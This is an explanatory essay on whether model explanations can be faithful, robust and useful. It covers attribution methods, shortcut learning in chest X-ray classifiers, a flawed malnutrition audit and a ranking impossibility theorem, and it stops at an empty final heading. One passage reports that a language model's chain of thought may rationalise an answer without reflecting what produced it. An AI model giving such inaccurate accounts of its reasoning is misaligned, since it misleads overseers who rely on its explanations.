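# Can a deployed model's explanations be faithful, robust and useful at once?

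## What do faithfulness, robustness and utility mean for an explanation?

Explainability research is the part of machine learning that studies why a model produces its outputs. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody can read them and see why the model flagged one patient's record as a case of flu. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations. An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output, and it may consist of scores for the parts of the input, a changed version of the input, or a passage of text.

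People need explanations most when they have to act on a model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished two decisions an explanation might inform: whether to trust a single prediction enough to act on it, and whether to trust a model enough to deploy it.

For either decision, the explanation should be faithful, be robust and have utility. A faithful explanation accurately describes what drove the output. A robust one stays much the same when something that should not matter changes. An explanation has utility if a particular person does a particular task better with it than without it. Papers do not use these terms consistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in use and found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity, which is elsewhere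 a common synonym for faithfulness.

### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each feature of the input a score for its importance to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The attribution lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, each with a weight. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

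Their method, LIME, produces such a list without using the model's internals. To explain how the model classified a document, LIME makes many copies with random words missing and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original and using only a limited number of words. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. They describe how the original model behaves near that document and may be quite wrong about how it behaves elsewhere.

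*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the other widely used attribution method. SHAP starts from a baseline output, the one the model would give without any feature values, then adds the features one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. When features interact, the size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The resulting scores are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. They add up exactly to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which makes SHAP an additive attribution. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine this property with two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Computing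 the scores exactly takes a lot of computation, so in practice the software approximates them.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different output. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define it for a binary classifier as the closest input with the opposite label, under a chosen distance measure. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $15,000, and the closest application it would approve has the same income but only $11,000 of debt. That application is the counterfactual, and the applicant can see from it that $4,000 less debt would have been enough.

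Language models can also explain their own outputs. These self-explanations include the chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and justifications that it writes afterwards. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses a fact-checking case in which a claim about the Rodney King riots mentions "the most populous county in the USA" and the evidence mentions Los Angeles County. An attribution would highlight words such as "Rodney" and "California". A chain of thought might state that the riots took place in Los Angeles County, which is the country's most populous, so the evidence supports the claim. Unlike a later justification, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. But Sun notes that a coherent chain of thought may still rationalise an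 answer without reflecting the factors that produced it.

### The model's accuracy is a separate matter

Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct. An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the output it explains is correct.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME then showed that some predictions depended on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not for the right reason. A reader who saw only the accuracy figure would have trusted this classifier. An explanation that highlighted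 theological words instead would have looked better but misinformed the reader.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that tests of faithfulness should never use the correct answers to the task, because those answers reflect people's ideas about what the model should do, whereas the tests concern what it did. Researchers must be able to explain a model's mistakes as readily as its successes.

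### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. No one can observe that process directly in a large model, so researchers test for the consequences a faithful explanation should have. The standard test is ablation, removing or masking part of the input to see whether the output changes.

Ablation comes in two forms. Here, f(x) is the model's output on input x, and S is the set of features that an explanation marks as important.

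- The necessity test, which the literature often calls comprehensiveness, removes S and keeps the rest. It measures |f(x) − f(x without S)|. A large value is good: the features on the list made a difference.
- The sufficiency test keeps S and removes everything else. It measures |f(x) − f(x with only S)|. Here a small value is good, since the listed features alone reproduce the output.

Suppose the flu model gives a patient a 0.9 probability of flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache. If removing those two symptoms lowers the probability to 0.3, the necessity score is 0.6. If keeping only those two gives a probability of 0.85, the sufficiency gap is 0.05. The explanation does well on both measures because the necessity score is high and the sufficiency gap is small.

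Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with a baseline, such as zero, an average or a grey patch. Subhash and colleagues stress that the choice of baseline strongly affects the score. Sun points out that an input with parts missing may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handled the original.

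Even with a perfectly transparent model and an agreed baseline, the two tests can disagree. For example, a model might have two binary features, x₁ and x₂, and output 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1), so the output is 1, and removed features are set to a baseline of 0. Removing just one feature, whichever it is, leaves the output at 1, so by that measure neither feature matters, even though either one alone is enough to produce the output.

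| Features in the explanation | Output with only these kept | Output with these removed |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |

An explanation that names only x₁ therefore passes the sufficiency test with a gap of 0 and fails the necessity test with a score of 0. An explanation that names both features passes both tests but doesn't show that one of them was redundant.

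The Shapley value treats the features alike. If x₁ comes first, it moves the output from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(1, 0) = 1, a contribution of 1. If x₁ comes second, it moves the output from f(0, 1) = 1 to f(1, 1) = 1, a contribution of 0. The two orders have equal weight, so

φ₁ = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½,

and by symmetry φ₂ = ½ as well. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output and the baseline output, as an additive attribution requires. But no removal of a feature from this model ever changes the output by a half. And a model that outputs 1 only if x₁ *and* x₂ are both 1 receives exactly the same scores at (1, 1), although there each feature is necessary and neither is sufficient. A reader who has only the pair (½, ½) cannot tell which of the two models she is dealing with. Subhash and colleagues make the general point: when features act together, a list with one score per feature cannot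 fully match the way they produced the output.

The word "process" is also ambiguous. A programmer could implement the "or" model with code that reads x₁ first and reads x₂ only if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 1), this program never reads x₂, so "the output is 1 because x₁ is 1" describes exactly what it did. A second program could read x₂ first. Both programs give the same output for every input, so ablating inputs can't distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning, but these two programs make the same predictions with different reasoning. The difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about what the model does with its inputs, but finding out how the computation ran requires evidence from inside the model.

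Dasgupta and colleagues define faithfulness in another way, over groups of inputs. Their first measure, consistency, is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same output. If an image classifier explains the label "savannah" by "contains a zebra", other images with that explanation should also get the label "savannah". Their second measure, sufficiency, covers every image that contains a zebra, even one that the system explains by its baobab tree. Unlike the ablation test of the same name, it compares whole natural inputs and deletes nothing. Both measures depend on which inputs turn up in practice, so an explanation system can be more faithful in one setting than in another.

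When these tests conflict, an overseer has to decide case by case which to believe, based on what the explanation is for. Some failures disqualify a method in every case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates a check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, which is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the method's output stays the same, it explains nothing about the model. Among methods that pass, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simpler than the model always loses some information, so a critic who looks hard enough will always find an input where the explanation does not match the model. They would rather researchers established how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than kept proving that no method is perfect.

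### Robustness

The usual measure of robustness compares the explanations of nearly identical inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a ratio. Write E(x) for the explanation of input x as a list of scores, and search a small neighbourhood of x for the input x′ that makes this quantity largest:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

The ratio divides the distance between the two explanations by the distance between the two inputs. Take two loan applications that lie 0.1 apart on a common scale. If their attributions for income and debt are (0.60, 0.20) and (0.58, 0.22), the explanations are about 0.03 apart and the ratio is about 0.3. If the second attribution is instead (0.20, 0.60), with the two values swapped, the ratio is about 5.7. No value counts as a pass, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the ratio only to compare methods.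 *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) also applies the ratio to attributions.

A large ratio is a defect only if the model itself treats the two inputs alike. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested an image classifier that recognised a photograph of a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. They searched for a small alteration that would disturb the explanation as much as possible, and found one that people could barely see. The classifier still gave "bull mastiff", with probability 0.7307, but the map of important pixels looked very different. In a simpler experiment with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points. So the stability of an explanation depends on both the model and the method, and L(x) alone does not separate their effects.

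The ratio also measures the worst case, so a method that behaves well almost everywhere but badly at a few isolated points scores poorly. For that reason, some researchers average the change over random neighbours instead. The average better suits someone who expects ordinary inputs, and the maximum someone who is worried about an unlucky or adversarial one.

An explanation can be robust to more than small changes in the input. A company that retrains its model on the same data from a different random starting point may still refuse an applicant, but for different reasons. The explanation method can also introduce variation. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design because it generates a new random set of altered inputs on every run. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, had called it fairly robust to this sampling noise because distant samples carry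 little weight. The two judgements are easier to reconcile given that the noise falls as LIME draws more samples.

For language models, the natural test of robustness is whether the explanation stays the same when the question is reworded. The distance ratio is poorly suited to this test because sentences do not vary by tiny continuous amounts, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that this makes robustness measures hard to apply to text. One can still ask the same question in several wordings, keep those that get the same answer, and compare the explanations. Attributions can be compared by counting how many of the top-scoring words they share, but somebody has to judge whether two written explanations give the same reasons in different words.

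People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so robustness against an adversary is a stricter demand than robustness against chance.

Evidence for one of these forms of robustness is weak evidence for another. An explanation can stay stable under small changes to the input and still change completely when the company retrains the model. That change may be correct. If the retrained model relies on debt where the old one relied on income, an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them, so robustness to retraining can conflict with faithfulness.

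### Utility and plausibility

An explanation's utility depends on the reader and the task. Sun describes it as whether the explanation helps the user achieve an intended goal, such as making more accurate decisions. The basic way to measure it is an experiment in which one group of people does the task with only the model's outputs and another also gets the explanations. The difference in performance is the utility. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 wrong outputs without explanations and 70 with them, the explanations raise those reviewers' detection rate on that task by ten percentage points. The first group has to see the outputs too, because otherwise the measured difference would include any help from the model's answer.

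The task may be to decide whether to accept an output, choose between two models, repair a faulty one, or predict what the model will do on a new input. Different tasks need different explanations. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because she will spend effort on whatever it contains. The scientist can remove false entries herself, so leaving out a real effect would harm her more. A single utility score for an explanation method therefore means little unless we know who used the method and for what.

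Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of whether the model was correct and whether the explanation is faithful. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for their opinion of an explanation, or by comparing the words it highlights with those human annotators would have highlighted. Neither method examines how the model works. The newsgroup explanation that listed "Posting" and "Host" was implausible but valuable, because it exposed what the classifier was relying on.

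A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, because she will rely on it in a decision with legal consequences. Language models' explanations of their own outputs raise the same concern on a larger scale. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train these models makes their explanations plausible by default, but how to evaluate their faithfulness remains an open problem.

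Utility does not establish faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with an invented case. A system highlights words in a text to explain a model's output, choosing random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, distrust those outputs and make better decisions. A user who noticed the pattern could identify every error. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with what drove the model. The same effect occurs in less extreme cases. Whenever explanations look even a little better for correct outputs than for wrong ones, users will perform better, however unfaithful the explanations are. An experiment that shows improved decisions is therefore good evidence of utility but, taken alone, no evidence of faithfulness.

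### Each property is easy to achieve alone

An explanation method that attributes every loan decision to income, whoever the applicant is, is perfectly robust. The distance between any two of its explanations is zero, so L(x) is zero everywhere, and retraining or rewording doesn't change them. But the method gives no information about any particular decision. In the "or" model, three of the four possible inputs produce the output 1 and one produces 0. If the inputs are equally common, giving them all the same explanation results in a consistency, in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense, of ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = 0.625, which is the same as the chance that two random inputs produce the same output.

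An explanation can also be perfectly faithful if it consists of the model's full code and weights. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that complete faithfulness is often impossible with anything less than a complete description of the model. The code and weights are also robust to changes of input, since they are the same for every case. But if the model has billions of weights, they don't help a loan officer or a doctor.

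Utility does not require any connection to the model. A reviewer who is given the correct answer will catch nearly every error the model makes. That answer would help her just as much if the model worked in a completely different way, so it explains nothing about the model. It can also be given only when somebody already knows it.

Some models have explanations that are faithful, robust and useful at once. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The sentence "output 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1" faithfully describes everything the two-feature model does with its inputs, does not vary from case to case, and lets a reader predict every output. Other models are too large for anyone to use as their own explanation. An explanation of such a model has to leave something out, and what remains may not be faithful, robust and useful at the same time, for the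 same reader and the same task.

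## How can an accurate model have explanations that fail on all three?

An accurate model can have explanations that are unfaithful, unstable and useless all at once. A constructed case shows how.

A hospital group trains a classifier to detect a lung disease in X-ray scans. One site treats most of the patients who have the disease, and each site's scanner prints its own marker in the corner of the image. The classifier has learned to use only the marker, so it outputs "disease" for marker A and "healthy" for marker B. The marker matches the diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 test scans, so the classifier's accuracy is 95%. A separate program, the explainer, produces a heatmap for each scan, an attribution that colours the pixels by importance. The heatmap always highlights a patch of lung tissue.

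If the developers blank out the lungs in all 1,000 scans, no prediction changes, so the heatmap scores 0 on the necessity test every time. But replacing marker A with marker B reverses the prediction every time.

Adding invisible noise to the scan leaves the marker legible and the classifier's output unchanged, but the highlighted patch moves from one lung to the other. The classifier treats both versions identically, so the instability comes entirely from the explainer.

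The heatmaps for the 50 wrong predictions look like those for the 950 right ones, so a reviewer with time to recheck 100 scans would find five errors on average whether she chose them by heatmap or at random. In practice she might find fewer, because the heatmaps highlight lung tissue, where a radiologist expects the evidence to be, and she could decide after seeing them not to recheck anything.

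A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner of every scan. It wouldn't separate the 50 errors from the rest either, since the classifier uses the corner each time. But after seeing a few of these heatmaps, the reviewer would know that nobody should deploy the model. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between deciding whether to trust a prediction and deciding whether to trust a model, and here the faithful explanation helps only with the decision about the model.

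Suppose the group then sells the classifier to a hospital where the marker carries no information about the diagnosis. If a share p of the patients there have the disease and a share q of the scans carry marker A, the expected accuracy is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When half the patients have the disease, the accuracy is 50% whatever q is. It is also 50% when 10% have the disease and the two markers are equally common. But if 10% have it and every scan carries marker B, the accuracy is 90%, and the classifier misses every patient who is ill. A buyer who tested the classifier at the new hospital but checked only its accuracy could therefore still be reassured.

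An explainer could plausibly highlight the lungs whatever the model does. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which heatmaps, also called saliency maps, stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the model's weights. Such maps may trace the edges in an image and have little to do with the model's decision.

### Shortcuts in real medical classifiers

Real classifiers have relied on hospital markers too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on markers specific to each hospital. The markers predicted pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than at others.

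Neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays are a well-documented case. Several groups had reported accurate ones, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to see what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The 408 positive training images were mostly figures from scientific publications, and the negative ones came from the archive of a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore distinguished sick patients from healthy ones. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, did badly on images from the original sources.

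Saliency maps helped show why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the letters mattered by exchanging them between one positive and one negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. They also exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. This model had a shortcut, but its explanations, like those of the newsgroup classifier, were faithful enough to reveal the shortcut and useful to the investigators.

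DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at old ones. If either correlates with the disease in both places, a model can use it and pass the test.

Later work has found the same pattern in newer models. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on top of a large pretrained medical image model, using much the same public data. Its accuracy was 88.6% with both classes weighted equally. It classified every image from the American archive correctly, but on images from the other source it diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. According to an attribution method, the pretrained model treated COVID-19 images as similar because of text printed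 on them.

Sometimes a model uses a visible treatment as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with a chest drain and 0.770 on those without. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the network did best on patients who had already been diagnosed. In their own tests of the newer model MedCLIP, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without. That comparison is unreliable, though, because three of the five images they inspected with the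 label "no drain" did show one.

A highlighted marker isn't proof of a shortcut. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head, a component that weights parts of the image, that concentrated on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the text in those images with realistic tissue, the head gave more weight to the lungs. But when they switched the head off in a diagnostic classifier, only 5% of predictions changed, and they changed no more often in those images than in the others. Switching off three suspect heads together changed 10%, again with no difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. Their result fits equally well with a classifier that doesn't use the text at all, especially as the head already behaved this way in a network trained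 only on general images. The text clearly affects the head, but finding out whether it also affects the output takes a test like the one in which DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters.

### Heatmaps that look the same for right and wrong outputs

In the constructed case, heatmaps cannot help a reviewer find errors because they do not depend on the model. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found much the same result for heatmaps that do depend on the model in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

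Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, then used AUC to test how well this measure separated correct flags from wrong ones. At the training hospital, the AUC was 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other, both close to chance. The networks' own confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on confidence did not meaningfully improve it at any site, and the data rule out an improvement of more than 0.011.

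In Hanoi, one network's heatmaps contained some information, with an AUC of 0.618. But the error detector had learned at the training hospital that a concentrated heatmap was a slight sign of error, and in Hanoi the relation was reversed, so including the heatmaps made the detector worse.

The heatmaps did change when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the networks' final layers, so they offer another explanation for the poor error detection. They argue that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct detection. The study reduced each heatmap to one number and involved no radiologists. A person viewing the heatmaps might notice something the number misses, and only experiments with human reviewers can settle whether that happens.

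### The Madagascar audit

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, aimed to measure faithfulness and robustness together. Their models predict the level of chronic malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar from 83 features, including rainfall, rice production and market prices. The dataset has 253 records in four classes. They trained a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and a neural network. On the 45 test records, the AUC averaged over the classes was 0.999 for the random forest, 0.992 for XGBoost and 0.999 for the neural network. They then audited the SHAP and LIME explanations of 30 test records.

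To measure robustness, they added slight random noise to a record ten times and compared the importance scores before and after. A score of 1 means that the explanation didn't change. To measure faithfulness, which they call fidelity, they replaced the k features that the explanation ranked highest with their average values and computed

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|,

for values of k from 3 to 82. The Trust Score is the average of robustness and fidelity.

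For some records, SHAP gave every feature in the XGBoost model an importance of zero, and the robustness formula broke down. After Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each score, robustness was 0.978 with SHAP and 0.658 with LIME. Fidelity with SHAP was 0.620 whether they removed 3 features or 82. They conclude that an AUC above 0.99 does not guarantee trustworthy explanations.

That conclusion is right, but the audit supports it less well than it appears to. The fidelity formula is backwards because it gives a higher score, F, when removing the top features changes the output less. If removing them lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, F is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or about 0.33. If removing them changes nothing, F is 1. Ralinirina and colleagues instead read a high score as a sign that the features mattered. They single out LIME on the neural network, where they take a fidelity of 0.984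 for the top three features as proof that those features are important. By their formula, removing those features changed the output by only 1.6%.

The published Trust Scores use the formula as printed, so they contain the same error. The last column of the table shows the scores recalculated with 1 − F in place of F.

| Model and explainer | Robustness | Change in output without the top three features | Trust Score, published | Trust Score, fidelity reversed |
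|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 14.2% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 12.5% | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 38.0% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 37.8% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 16.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 1.6% | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Reversing the sign drops the neural network with LIME from second place to last. But it also puts XGBoost with SHAP, the only pair with empty explanations, in first place, so it doesn't fix the Trust Score. One reason is that all-zero explanations, like any constant ones, get a perfect robustness score. Ralinirina and colleagues don't report how many of the 30 records had such explanations, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.978 comes from them.

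Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the zero SHAP scores to a model so confident that no feature matters, but a fault in the computation seems at least as likely. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, so they can all be zero only if the two outputs are equal. A confident prediction of one class out of four would normally be far from the baseline.

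The flat fidelity of 0.620 also has two possible meanings. Ralinirina and colleagues take it to mean that the feature ranking is uninformative. But XGBoost may depend on only one or two features, which both explainers correctly place in the top three, so removing the other eighty makes no further difference. In that case the explanations would be very good. The audit doesn't include a comparison with removing three features at random, which would have distinguished the two possibilities, because the output would move much less if the explainers had found the right ones.

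The data are also sparse. One class has only 3 cases, and its proportional share of the 45 test records is about half a case. Regularised versions of the models, constrained to fit the training data less closely, got higher Trust Scores in all six pairings. But a constrained model may simply react less when features are removed, and the formula gives a higher score for that.

The audit shows that an accurate model can come with explanations that contain no information, at least for some records. It doesn't show an accurate model whose explanations fail on all three properties, because it didn't measure utility. It didn't have nutrition officers or anyone else use the explanations for a task.

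### Why accuracy guarantees none of the three

Calculating a model's accuracy does not involve its explanations. The hospital group in the constructed case could replace its heatmap software without changing any predictions.

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) offers a typology in which an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explainer gives a faithful explanation that meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. High accuracy meets only the first condition, so an explanation can still fail because of the explainer or the user.

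An explainer can be unfaithful, like the one that highlights lungs, or unstable, like LIME, which relies on random samples. Two faithful explainers can also contradict each other because they define importance differently.

The model can also cause instability, even if it is highly accurate, because accuracy on test cases doesn't measure how steeply the output varies between them. Bove and colleagues add that users may perceive an inconsistency that isn't there. For example, a doctor may see one when two patients seem alike to her but the model treats them as very different.

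Even a faithful and stable explanation can fail to help its user. In one design workshop that Bove and colleagues cite, many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the feature scores a diagnostic tool gave them. Other studies found that people trust a system more when it offers an explanation, whatever the explanation's quality, and that they find longer explanations more plausible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also notes that networks can exploit cues that people cannot readily see. A heatmap of a medical image might show exactly where such a cue is, but the radiologist would still find nothing there.

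The typology itself doesn't cover correct predictions made for bad reasons. It classes the model as faulty when a prediction is wrong, so the marker classifier isn't faulty on the 950 scans it gets right, even though its reason is bad in all 1,000. A language model that reaches a correct answer through reasoning steps it didn't need raises a similar difficulty. Accuracy satisfies even the model's part of the typology only if the reason for a correct output doesn't matter, but that reason matters a great deal to someone about to use the model at another hospital.

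Bove and colleagues also classify explanations that contradict an expert's knowledge as a user-specific failure, although they accept that these can expose faults in the system. A heatmap that highlighted the corner marker would count as such a failure, but it would be the most valuable one the hospital could get. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, partly because developers can do it without recruiting users. For the marker classifier, developers would blank the lungs in the 1,000 scans and run them again before any radiologist saw a heatmap.

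## Does making explanations stable make them less faithful?

Stabilising the X-ray heatmap would not have made it less faithful, because it was not faithful to begin with. The harder case is an explanation that describes a model accurately and changes because the model changes. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a theorem about this conflict between stability and faithfulness for explanations that rank features by importance.

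### The attribution impossibility theorem

Write φⱼ(f) for the overall importance of feature j in model f, which is usually the average size of the feature's SHAP scores over many cases. Caraker and colleagues define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
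- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

They assume that when features j and k are correlated, training can produce one model in which j is more important and another in which k is. They call this the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the same data about equally well.

Their main example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. To put numbers on it, let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ her debt-to-income ratio, with the sign of x₂ reversed so that higher is better. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.85. Suppose that repayment depends equally on the two, and that two training runs produce these models:

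A(x) = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂

B(x) = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂

If the two features are interchangeable in the data, the models have exactly the same average error. Their scores for an applicant differ by 0.4(x₁ − x₂). This difference has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.97 for the scores. Yet SHAP ranks income as the most important feature in model A and the debt ratio as the most important in model B.

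The proof takes four steps:

1. By assumption, training can produce a model A in which j is more important than k, and a model B in which k is more important than j.
2. A stable ranking is the same for A and B.
3. If the ranking is also complete, it puts either j above k or k above j.
4. If it puts j first, it is unfaithful to B. If it puts k first, it is unfaithful to A.

So no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model. The bank can fix an order for income and the debt ratio, but if the two features are perfectly symmetric, that order will be wrong for half the models the bank might train.

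Some training methods tend to produce lopsided models like A and B. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree splits on income, it captures much of what income and the debt ratio have in common, so the ratio adds less to later trees. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, may drop one of the features. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the two features get nearly equal importance. The conflict disappears if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training procedure is designed to favor one feature.

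The proof is short because the definition of stability is strict. A stable ranking can't depend on the model, so it can't fit two models that differ. The definition of faithfulness is lenient, because it treats SHAP scores as the truth about the model even though SHAP gives identical scores to the "or" and "and" models at (1, 1). The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often retraining actually reverses a ranking.

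Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads are independent researchers, and their paper is a preprint. They checked its proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. The central theorem's only assumption is the Rashomon property. Other results need up to 16 further axioms, one of which is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. Lean can't check whether an axiom is true of real models, and the proofs don't cover the experiments. Caraker and colleagues derive from their axioms that in gradient boosting, the dominant feature of a pair with correlation ρ is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other. For ρ = 0.9 that ratio is 5.26, but the ratio they measured, using split counts, was 1.99 for trees with one split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep.

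### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets (68%).

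The 68% figure counts a dataset with one unstable pair the same as a dataset with hundreds. It rises steeply with the number of features, from 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features to 93% of the larger ones. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate, since a test with 20 models will miss about two-thirds of pairs that flip exactly 10% of the time. But the estimate could also be too high, because a pair that flips only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have about a 79% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent.

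Whether two correlated features swap places in a ranking also depends on how close they are in importance. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in nearly half of the comparisons, close to the theoretical maximum. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important.

The credit example shows the same dependence. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons. Caraker and colleagues warn that the random seed could determine whether a notice cites insufficient income or excessive debt, with each appearing about half the time. In their simulated credit data, however, income and debt-to-income ratio swapped ranks only 8% of the time, despite a correlation of 0.99. In 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, they found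 no unstable pairs.

A simulation with five correlated kinds of income, including salary, bonus and overtime, gave a more worrying result. For 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used. This figure appears to include every applicant for whom even one model gave a different top reason, so two given models would disagree less often. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which might not matter much to an applicant.

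The experiments have some inconsistencies. In one table, rankings flip 48% of the time when two features have a correlation of 0.9 and their effects differ by 0.2. In another, they never flip in what seems to be the same setting.

### Averaging over many models

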